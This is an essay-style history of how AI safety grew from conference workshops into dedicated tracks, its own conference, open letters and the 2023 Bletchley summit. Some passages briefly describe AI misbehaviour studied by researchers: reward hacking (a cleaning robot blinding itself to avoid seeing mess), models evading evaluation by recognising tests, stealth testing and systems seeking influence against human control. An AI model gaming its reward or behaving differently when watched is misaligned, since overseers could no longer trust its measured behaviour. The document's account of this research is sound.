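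Workshops are side meetings, usually a day long, that researchers propose and the conference's organizers approve. They are easier to get into than the main track and count for much less. The organizers of a safety workshop at ICLR in 2019 told authors there would be "no formal published proceedings" and that they could submit the same paper elsewhere at the same time, according to EasyChair's *SafeML ICLR2019*. In Lampel and Meyer's terms, a workshop has a weak mandate. The main track confers nearly all the academic credit, so its reviewers largely decide what counts as a contribution.

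A research topic can move from a workshop to its own conference in stages. Someone runs a workshop and repeats it, the call for papers lists the topic as a keyword, the topic gets a special track with its own chairs, and finally it may get a conference. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) note in *AI Development for the Public Interest* that fairness researchers had gone from an ICML workshop to their own conference by 2017. Safety researchers did not get a conference until 2025, and theirs also covers ethics.

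### June 2016

Several of the first steps came within a single month. On June 23, 2016, ICML in New York hosted the workshop "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild". In the call for papers, *CfP* (Steinhardt, 2016), Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford asked how anyone can be confident that a system with a good past record will also perform well on new or hostile inputs. His examples were self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants.

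Steinhardt and four colleagues from Stanford, Berkeley, Cambridge and Toronto ran the workshop again at NIPS that December. Their abstract, NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, added the question of how to build autonomous systems safely once there are too many of them for people to monitor. That question could have interested both engineers of self-driving cars and readers of Bostrom. CSER, the Cambridge center on existential risk, co-sponsored the event and explained the purpose in CSER's own *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, writing that regular workshops of this kind "embed safety in the wider field, and provide a publication venue". It counted 29 papers at the December meeting.

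Four days after the ICML workshop, a larger and more official meeting, on AI safety and control, began in Pittsburgh. It was the third of four public workshops on AI that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held that year. Carnegie Mellon University co-hosted it, and William Scherlis, who directed the university's software research institute, organized it. Spice (2016), in *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, announced 17 technical experts, with presenters from DARPA, the National Security Council, Google, Microsoft and Uber among others. The sample problem was a car that drives into a highway construction zone on a rainy night and needs to hand control back to its driver. The 2009 panel had already asked for research on that handover, and at least four of its members (Horvitz, Mitchell, Veloso and Dietterich) were on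 the program in Pittsburgh. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* shows that Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute also spoke on the first day, which was a technical workshop.

In October the White House office published its conclusions from the series. It recommended "investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed", which MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called very promising. The recommendation did not itself provide funding, though, and the Pittsburgh workshop probably mattered more because it presented safety to engineers as an ordinary engineering subject.

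### A list of things to work on

Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain and later a founder of Anthropic, spoke on the first day in Pittsburgh. That same month, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had set out five problems that they considered "ready for experimentation today". The paper was about accidents, in which a designer has one task in mind but the finished system does something harmful and unexpected. It illustrated each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

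- *Negative side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Nobody told it to care about vases.
- *Reward hacking.* A robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess can switch off its own vision.
- *Scalable oversight.* The robot should throw out candy wrappers and keep stray cellphones, but it can only rarely ask people whether they have lost something.
- *Safe exploration.* It should experiment with mopping strategies, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
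- *Distributional shift.* Habits that work in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking arise because the designer specified the wrong objective. Scalable oversight is a problem when the designer can recognize good behavior but checking it often is impractical. The remaining two problems come from the learning process.

The paper then shows what work on these problems could involve, using side effects as an example. A designer could subtract a penalty that grows with the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the room's current state, sᵢ, and its initial state, s₀, but the robot would then resist every change to the room, including changes that people make. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing. However, "nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is halfway through carrying a heavy box. The result also depends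 on how the designer measures distance, because a spinning fan can be described as either constant or always changing.

A different approach would limit the robot's *empowerment*, a quantity from information theory. It is the maximum mutual information between the robot's possible future actions and the future state of its surroundings, or roughly how precisely the robot can control what happens next. This approach also goes wrong, because a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for at most one bit of empowerment if the robot can only press it or not press it.

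A student could start a research project on any of these failures without having an opinion about superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues intended this, writing that extreme scenarios can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision" and that researchers can discuss accidents productively without them. Unlike the agenda from Puerto Rico, their paper mostly discussed ordinary systems, though they expected the same problems to grow in importance as AI advanced.

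*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still calls the 2016 paper's list a commonly cited taxonomy. It is hard to tell how much of the list's success came from its ideas and how much from its six authors, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley and were well known to reviewers. Safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizable literature, which the 2016 paper reviews at length, while side effects and reward hacking had much less. The list mainly gave researchers in the older specialties a new reason for the work they were already doing.

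### Workshops become routine

A few safety papers passed main-track review early, but for several years most safety work at these conferences appeared in workshops. The Future of Life Institute reported "a lot of AI-safety-related content" at NIPS 2016, where the main track included "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The paper describes a robot and a person working together toward the person's goals, which the robot has to learn. Hadfield-Menell also helped organize that year's workshop.

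The workshop "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" returned at ICML in 2017, with a program divided into robustness, awareness and adaptation. From 2019, the SafeAI workshops ran at AAAI and the AISafety workshops at IJCAI, both general AI conferences. By 2023, two or three reviewers assessed each paper in these workshops, and the papers appeared in a permanent online series, which was more than the ICLR workshop had offered. The credit was still modest. In their call for papers, SafeAI's organizers compared the series to a preprint server, where anyone can post a paper, and let authors opt out of it. They also planned a special journal issue.

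In 2021, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, by Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, described AI safety as "still a nascent research community" with "no independent conference", although workshops and panels on it were regularly held at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. This was twelve years after the first Asilomar meeting and six after Puerto Rico. It is fair to call this field maintenance, because people who already cared about safety could meet several times a year, but doctoral students still had to get their safety papers accepted as work on other topics.

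The ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS in December 2022 offered cash prizes, which workshops seldom do. Some were for papers that explained how their results related to the wider risks of AI. Prizes can make up for part of the credit that workshop papers lack, and they can reward discussion that a main-track reviewer might tell an author to cut.

### AAAI makes room

AAAI went further and gave the subject its own track. In its *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI*, "new for AAAI-23", AAAI asked for work on safe control, uncertainty, anomaly detection and formal verification. These topics read like the concerns of people who build robots and spacecraft, and one of the three chairs, Ashkan Jasour, worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The call included a warning about "catastrophic failures" but did not mention alignment or superintelligence. For 2024 AAAI renamed the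 track "Safe, Robust and Responsible AI".

AAAI made a larger change for its 2025 conference, announcing a special track on AI alignment with "Superintelligence" among the keywords for papers. AAAI, whose 2009 panel had wanted to reassure the public, was now asking for papers on how to control and monitor systems that may surpass human intelligence. Hadfield-Menell, by then at MIT, had helped run a workshop in 2016 to give safety papers a venue. He was now one of the track's five chairs, helping to decide which safety papers deserved full academic credit. The other chairs included Yoshua Bengio and two researchers from Anthropic.

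The chairs wanted to present these problems as "fundamental research questions on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". Authors used the regular submission procedure, but reviewers applied slightly different criteria, such as whether a paper placed itself within the field of AI alignment and discussed earlier approaches. Ignoring that literature, which a main-track reviewer might never have read, counted against an author in the new track. This is a fairly good sign that alignment had become a field in DiMaggio and Powell's sense.

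The arrangement also separated alignment from the rest of the conference. Authors had to choose between this track and the main one, and AAAI did not transfer papers between them. A computer vision specialist could attend every year without ever being asked to review an alignment paper.

The 2025 track filled a 586-page proceedings volume (AAAI 2025). The 2026 track had 106 papers, according to the computer-science bibliography dblp (*40th AAAI 2026*). That is a respectable body of work but a small part of the conference, whose main track drew nearly 29,000 submissions (AAAI 2026).

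ChatGPT cannot explain the first safety track, because authors submitted papers to it in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The workshops and the existing research on robustness are more likely explanations. ChatGPT is a more plausible influence on the alignment track, which AAAI opened for submissions in July 2024. By then, millions of people had used a system whose makers openly struggled to control what it said, and a general AI conference would probably have found some place for the topic even without the earlier workshops. The workshops probably had more influence on the track's form and on who ran it.

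The big machine-learning conferences made less visible changes. For 2025, ICLR had authors choose from a list of subject areas that included one for alignment, fairness, safety, privacy and societal considerations, so safety papers had a listed category within ordinary review. NeurIPS ran a track for position papers, which argue for a view and need not report a new method. In 2025, Hua Shen and colleagues used that track for *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, which argues that alignment involves people adapting to AI as well as AI adapting to people. They say they based the argument on more than 400 papers.

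### A conference of its own

The gap that Dean and colleagues had noted closed on February 6, 2025, when the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) opened its first conference at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Attendance was free but by invitation, and people applied with a statement of interest or an abstract, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025) lists the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton (a pioneer of deep learning), Joseph Stiglitz (an economist) and Maria Ressa (a journalist) among the speakers.

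The organizers timed the first IASEAI conference for the days before a government summit in the same city, and it ended with a ten-point call to action, according to the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025). The second conference, in February 2026, came closer to what a doctoral student needed. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*, and AAAI Press handled the accepted papers, so a hiring committee can now look them up in the proceedings.

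The 58 items in the IASEAI proceedings vary widely in topic. One paper tests advanced models for stealth, and another proposes an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Others deal with companies' environmental claims, bias in images and text, and foot complications in diabetic patients. The conference is two years old and still has to earn its standing, so it is doubtful for now that a first-rate student would rather publish there than at NeurIPS.

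### What reviewers reward

To get into machine learning conferences, safety papers had to satisfy reviewers, who want results they can check, usually measurements on existing systems. This favors safety questions that can be studied on those systems.

The organizers of the 2019 ICLR workshop on safe machine learning wanted to bring together people who worked on near-term and long-term safety, and about 100 people came. Krakovna (2019) reports in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that 14 of the 35 accepted papers were about adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered slightly so that a system misreads them. Only 5 were about long-term safety, 2 were about fairness, and 1 was about privacy. Adversarial examples suit reviewers very well because a researcher can slightly alter a standard set of images, count how often the system goes wrong, and show that a new method lowers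 the count.

Reviewers were only partly responsible for this imbalance. Half of the near-term submissions were already about adversarial examples, so authors had done most of the selecting before review began. One would expect this, since researchers learn over their careers which papers get accepted and stop writing the others.

The 2026 alignment track shows a milder form of the same thing. Of its 106 titles, eleven contain "bench" or "benchmark", eleven contain "attack", and none contains "superintelligence", although AAAI (2025) had listed it as a keyword. Titles are a crude measure, and the track accepted work on reporting AI incidents and on the theoretical limits of alignment. It also accepted a benchmark for Chinese essay writing and a system for diagnosing melanoma. Once a label brings credit, people will apply it loosely, as some applicants for Musk's funding may have done.

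The questions that get less attention are mostly about systems nobody has built. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that reward hacking problems may have received so little study because an agent may have to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way. The opposite complaint is that a problem simple enough for an experiment may leave out the setting where the harm occurs, such as a hospital or a factory. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* takes three of the 2016 paper's five problems, matches each to a real case, and looks for difficulties that the standard definitions miss.

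There is good evidence that the discipline of peer review improved the work. The trouble with penalizing an agent for every change to a room, for example, is hard to see until someone writes the penalty down. Another example is quantilization, an idea from MIRI in which an agent picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the best one, which may exploit a mistake in its instructions. This sounds reasonable, but so do many ideas that fail. For the 2019 workshop, Ryan Carey altered several simple games so that the score the agent saw differed from the score that counted. In every game, the quantilizing agent did better on the true score than both an ordinary learning agent and one that imitated people. This is a small result on toy problems, but other researchers can repeat or overturn it, and discussion at Asilomar could not have produced it.

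Researchers at these conferences also recognized when an easy measurement was the wrong one. At the same workshop, Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher on adversarial examples, urged colleagues to look beyond tiny changes to images, and a panel asked for more realistic threats. The panels also warned that although near-term and long-term problems often resemble each other, a solution to one may not work for the other.

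On balance, the reply seems right for any danger that appears in a weak form in present systems, and the list of those dangers has grown quickly. The call for the 2027 alignment track (AAAI, 2026) replaces the keyword "Superintelligence" with "Recursive Self-Improvement" and includes the question of how people can oversee systems that do AI research themselves, which would have been speculation in 2016. The call also makes the preference for measurable work official by adding a criterion that rewards measurements, datasets and benchmarks.

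The reply is weakest when the danger being measured would itself distort the measurement. For example, a benchmark for honesty is of little use if a model behaves well only because it recognizes the benchmark. The 2027 chairs ask what happens to measurement "when systems recognize that they are being tested", and they have made the validity of evaluations a separate keyword.

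## What did open letters add?

Peer review decided which safety papers earned academic credit, but hardly anyone outside the profession followed those decisions. From March 2023, people worried about AI used open letters to try to reach ministers and newspaper readers more directly.

An open letter doesn't bring people together in one place, so it doesn't meet Lampel and Meyer's definition of a field-configuring event. Signers have no chance to talk informally, and most can only accept or decline a finished draft, whereas participants at Asilomar in 2017 amended the text. A letter can still change what people believe about one another's opinions. In its introduction to the *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, writes that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wants to "create common knowledge" of how many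 experts take them seriously. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A public list of names, like a meeting, could show researchers who keep quiet for fear of ridicule that others share their concerns.

The names have to be genuine, though. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) report in *Why They're Worried* that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks before it published its 2023 letter. FLI (2023) admitted in its FAQ that people maliciously added false names after someone shared the letter on social media too early. The organizers of the next big letter confirmed signers by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

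### A demand for six months

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated March 22, 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier and GPT-4, a stronger model, about a week earlier. The signers quoted OpenAI's remark that developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased computing power, and replied, "That point is now." They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included every key developer, and they said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, the companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that everyone followed them.

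The letter had more than 1,100 signers at its launch, and Fortune (2023) led its report with Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. FLI's page now shows 31,810 signatures, while Struckman and Kupiec counted more than 50,000 within two months. False names may explain some of the difference.

No leading company paused during the six months. The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) reported that the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings, the White House had called emergency meetings, and polls had shown widespread public concern. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 could have caused all of this without the letter, and the European Union had been working on its law since 2021. FLI also wrote that the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", although its own conferences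 in 2015 and 2017 had already discussed the subject.

### Why people signed

In a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec asked early signers what they were thinking when they signed. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 of the contributors. The sample is small, and people who agreed to talk may differ from those who didn't, but the answers are surprising enough to matter.

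Almost none of the signers had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signer expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. A large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. They talked more about disinformation, fraud, lost jobs, people growing attached to chatbots, and companies selling products their own engineers do not understand.

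Several people signed the pause letter because they wanted somebody to pay attention. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious" and believed it had slowed them down, though he admitted that nobody could know. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought a pause improbable, partly because no company trusted the others to stop too. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach governments because he thought regulators would make a difference and a thousand signatures would not. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in new situations, would have been happy with public attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed.

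These answers complicate the idea that open letters create common knowledge. Many of the experts who signed neither feared losing control of AI nor wanted training to stop, though someone who saw the list of names would naturally conclude that thousands of them did. A letter can therefore give people a wrong idea of what their colleagues think, especially if it is long and contains many complaints. The signers in the study did agree that companies were developing AI too fast.

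### Twenty-two words

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. Its signers said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war.

The one-sentence May statement was much harder to sign for reasons other than concern about extinction. Someone worried only about propaganda could sign the pause letter for its line about propaganda and ignore the one about nonhuman minds that might replace us. Anyone who signed the May statement was saying that AI might wipe out humanity and that governments should treat this as an urgent problem, so outsiders could infer a good deal about what each signer believed.

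Signing the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI revealed almost nothing about what the signer wanted done. The statement has no addressee, deadline or proposed measure, so a company could endorse it and continue training models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had not signed the pause letter, but all three signed this statement. So did Hinton and Bengio, professors at Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. Meta's leaders did not. The organizers attracted a broad range of signers as FLI had at Asilomar, by leaving out what people disagreed about. But while the Asilomar principles were mild in every respect, the 2023 statement warned of extinction, which few executives would have done publicly six years earlier.

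The statement was a single sentence, so it was also easy to quote in a speech. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in her State of the Union address on September 13, 2023. British prime minister Rishi Sunak quoted it on October 26, a few days before he hosted the first government summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

Company heads and other advisers probably persuaded Sunak directly to hold that summit, and the statement then made his decision easier to defend. He announced the summit on June 7, eight days after the statement appeared, which left very little time to think of an international summit and win American support for it. He had already met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on May 24, and his office's account of that meeting mentioned existential threats. When he spoke in October, he could cite hundreds of experts for a claim that might otherwise have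 sounded eccentric coming from a prime minister.

### The case for openness

Some people who cared about safety disliked the direction this was taking. Some developers release open models, which anybody can download, examine and change. Rules that restrict who may hold a powerful model would affect these developers most. In October 2023, shortly before the British summit, more than 1,800 people signed a letter coordinated by Mozilla (the maker of the Firefox browser) and Columbia University, which stated that for AI safety and security, "openness is an antidote not a poison".

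The argument for openness is that outsiders can find faults only in systems they can inspect. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Gemma Scope, a set of free tools for studying what happens inside Google's open Gemma models. It also compares open AI to computer security, where experts generally think that publishing defensive tools helps defenders more than attackers, who often get the tools anyway. The comparison is weaker for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because defenders can't stop a disease with a software update.

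Mozilla and Columbia followed the letter with meetings. After six weeks of preparation, more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists met in San Francisco in November 2024 and wrote a research agenda on openness and safety. François and colleagues, who include the hosts, say it informed parts of the French government's summit in February 2025. This letter produced more lasting results than the pause letter, probably because the organizers chose tasks they could do without anyone's permission.

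The letter also helped AI safety, the subject it was contesting. Its signers claimed the term for their own side rather than dismissing AI safety as a distraction, and people rarely bother to claim the term for a fringe idea.

### Presidents, princes and a deadline

The letters of 2025 drew a much wider range of signers. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* came out on September 22, 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. Its signers now include more than 90 organizations and more than 300 prominent figures, among them 11 former heads of state and ministers. The computer scientist Andrew Yao and the AI company Z.ai are among the Chinese signers. Mark Nitzberg, interim executive director of IASEAI, the association that runs the new safety conference, helped organize the call.

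The call's signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that nobody may cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The organizers offered examples, such as never letting AI launch nuclear weapons or pose as a human being, but endorsed no particular list and left that choice to scientists and diplomats. This made the call easy to join, but it left the hardest part, deciding on the limits, undone. As of early December 2026, governments do not appear to have reached such an agreement, and they face no penalty for missing the deadline.

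A month later, on October 22, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. FLI's page now shows 134,015 signatures, while *FLI Open Letters* lists 11,251 for the letter from Puerto Rico.

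Signers interpreted even this short text differently. One, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban. Another, Stuart Russell, said it only proposed requiring adequate safety measures and was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Both readings are defensible because the text calls for a ban with conditions, which amounts to a safety requirement if developers can meet the conditions and a plain ban if they can't.

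The statement also revived a common complaint that such letters rely on celebrity signatures, which are not evidence about whether engineers can control a machine. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) opened with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, before mentioning Hinton. Struckman and Kupiec had noticed the same pattern in 2023, when the press discussed Musk and Tegmark and paid almost no attention to the hundreds of specialists.

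The complaint is fair as far as the science goes. But the statement's second condition was public support, and the opinions of people outside the profession are relevant to that. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names evangelical leaders, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Rice and Bannon signed the same text, which showed politicians that the worry was not limited to one party. Famous signatories can also attract experts. Baeza-Yates disliked the pause letter's contents but signed partly because its best-known names gave it "a potential for public impact".

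FLI's use of its own poll deserves more suspicion. In the poll, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. Tegmark used the second figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95% would include anyone who wants light regulation or has no opinion.

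In March 2026, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* went further by collecting endorsements from organizations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Unions and churches can mobilize members and lobby for years, which individual signers seldom do.

### When researchers get their way

The letters discussed so far mostly came from people who could not stop anything themselves. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), by Haydn Belfield, who worked at CSER in Cambridge, reviews campaigns from 2013 to 2019 by AI researchers and technology workers, who had some power. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Also in April, 50 researchers said they would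 boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, over its suspected work on autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not do such work. Letters at Microsoft and Salesforce against contracts with immigration and border agencies had no such clear success.

Belfield explains the successes in two ways. As experts, AI researchers are persuasive when:

- the issue is new, prominent and uncertain;
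- they have access to the people who decide;
- they can offer respected data, and their aims suit existing institutions;
- they act early, before others have fixed the terms of the debate;
- they are more credible and more united than their opponents.

AI researchers have bargaining power as employees because companies struggle to replace them. They have more if their employer sells to the public, and so fears bad publicity, and if its products need constant maintenance. Weak unions and secrecy agreements reduce their power. Belfield concludes that the researchers' success had depended on a shared culture and scarce talent, and that both could fade. Universities were training more specialists, and a larger community whose members had not all attended the same small conferences might be less united. If this is right, conferences had helped researchers build political strength as well as a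 field.

Belfield chose the cases as illustrations, so they cannot show how often such campaigns fail. Still, Belfield's account fits the pause letter well, because the signers disagreed about why they had signed and most of them did not work for the companies they wanted to stop.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter of July 28, looked like a much better test. All its signers worked for leading AI companies. According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), 1,134 people signed on the first day, and the total soon passed 1,200. Fortune (2026) names Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among them. The signers warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which AI could advance faster than people can understand or control it. No company or country wanted to slow down alone, so the signers asked the US government to support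 an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

This is the problem of trust that Kuipers had described in 2023, now stated by the people who faced it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. The employees wanted only the means to slow down later, a smaller request than the immediate pause FLI had wanted in 2023.

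OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Altman also said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. The letter is better understood as a joint request by staff and management to a government than as employees bargaining with their employers, and it put little pressure on the companies. It also met opposition. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg argued on the same day that making superintelligence widely available would protect people from control by a few companies and governments.

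In October 2026 OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the July statement and that Jasmine Wang, one of the three, had coined the term "pacing". They fear that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI says it fired them for a breach of trust and not for raising safety concerns, and nothing links the dismissals to the July statement. But Belfield argued that companies listen to AI researchers because researchers are hard to replace. If the July signers are right that AI may soon do the research itself, their employers will have less reason to listen to them.

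## How did AI safety become a matter for heads of government?

In April 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, suggested that Britain host a global summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. The committee had also considered machines much cleverer than people, but thought the real risks of AI were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) shows that ministers mostly took the same view for the next four years. In 2019 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, asked the United Nations whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", but no policy immediately followed. In July 2022 the government was still asking regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns rather than "hypothetical or low risks".

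Britain finally held its summit in November 2023, at Bletchley Park, and devoted it to the kind of risk the Lords had put aside. Progress in AI explains much of the change. ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, and Fortune (2023) wrote in its report on the summit that very few people had seen AI as a serious threat before 2023.

Rishi Sunak, by then prime minister, had commercial reasons too. *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the UK government's announcement of June 7, cited the previous week's statement on extinction. It also mentioned that AI added £3.7 billion to the British economy and that Palantir, an American company, had chosen Britain for its new European headquarters for AI development. The announcement included praise from both Hassabis and Amodei. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped to prepare the summit, said in an interview with ChinaTalk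 (*Matt Clifford*) that Sunak saw a limited window of time and thought Britain was small and nimble enough to use it. Having DeepMind in London also gave politicians access to people like Hassabis.

### A short guest list with China on it

Clifford worked on the summit for only ten weeks, and the organizers made the job manageable by narrowing the subject and the guest list. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) set out plans for about 100 participants, to keep the discussion small and focused. The subject was "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the day. The organizers focused on the dangers of misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and of losing control over systems that people want to be "aligned with our values and intentions". They left bias, misinformation and mass automation to existing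 international bodies and national governments.

This agenda was very close to the one safety researchers had developed since 2015. It was much narrower than the organizers' definition of AI safety, which covered preventing any harm from AI, whether physical, psychological or economic.

The invitation to China caused the most trouble. According to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), Liz Truss, a former prime minister from Sunak's own party, urged him to reconsider it. Clifford answered that an international conversation about governing AI would not be credible unless the hosts at least invited China. He and colleagues went to Beijing and met much less resistance than they had expected.

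At the Beijing Academy of AI, researchers gave the visitors a presentation on the risks from AI systems that copy and improve themselves without human help, and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Clifford was struck by how closely this list matched what he would expect on the effective altruism movement's online forum. He did not know whether one had influenced the other, and his team had helped choose whom it met. But the two sides had never negotiated on this subject and already used the same terms, which is part of what makes a field. The summit did not have to create this vocabulary and deserves little credit for spreading it to Beijing.

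### What the governments signed

Officials did most of the bargaining over the declaration before the summit. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quotes a draft dated October 16 and reports that officials meant to settle the wording by October 25, a week before the summit. Several phrases changed between that draft and the final text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023).

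| Point | Draft of October 16 | Final declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Where the risk comes from | "The most significant of these risks arise from" misuse or issues of control | "Substantial risks may arise from" misuse or issues of control |
| Loss of control | Systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
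| Possible harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| What developers should monitor | "potentially dangerous capabilities" | "potentially harmful capabilities" |

The word "dangerous" occurs four times in the passages that Milligan and Deutsch quote and nowhere in the final text. The change to the phrase about control matters more. The draft contained a version of Omohundro's argument from the 2007 Singularity Summit about why machines might seek power. The negotiators replaced this with language about alignment. The idea that machines may seek power is harder for a government to accept, and to explain at home, than the idea that engineers make mistakes.

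In the final text of the Bletchley Declaration, twenty-eight countries and the European Union, among them the United States, China and India, agreed that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional". That phrase preserves the researchers' distinction between misuse and accidents. The signatories accepted that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which is the usual argument for testing them. They also said that developers of the most powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met through testing and evaluation.

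The declaration does not mention extinction, a pause or any penalty. Each country could still choose its own approach according to its circumstances and laws. The declaration also included a long paragraph on fairness, privacy, bias and other present concerns, so governments could sign without ranking future dangers first. Several of the Chinese academics who attended had signed a separate statement asking for stricter measures against what they called an existential risk.

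### Two days at Bletchley Park

The text was largely settled before the meeting, which served other purposes. The hosts chose Bletchley Park because Alan Turing and his colleagues broke German codes there during the Second World War, using machines that helped lead to the modern computer. The British technology minister, Michelle Donelan, invoked this history in her opening speech. In FCDO Services' *Scaling the summit*, a civil servant who looked after the Australian delegation recalls dashing around a "Summit Village" and handing out umbrellas in a storm. The guests included the US vice president, Kamala Harris, the Italian prime minister, the secretary-general of the United Nations, and Musk.

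Lampel and Meyer list ceremony of this kind among the defining features of a field-configuring event. At Bletchley, it probably influenced ministers in a way the text alone could not. A minister who privately feared that loss of control sounded like science fiction could see American and Chinese officials put their governments' names to a warning about it. This would change the minister's estimate of what other governments thought, even if the minister's own opinion stayed the same. The effect is a guess, since nobody seems to have asked the ministers.

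The second day was smaller. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies at a session on testing new models, but not China. Clifford described this as a deliberate two-layer design. He said the global layer, which included China, was always going to be "thin", while the layer among Western countries was substantial and growing.

Sunak ended the summit by interviewing Musk on a stage in London. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the interview a representative conclusion because it emphasized long-term risks and caused controversy. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, thought the interview silly. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he quotes a political reporter who called it "one of the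 maddest events I've ever covered".

### Objections and replies

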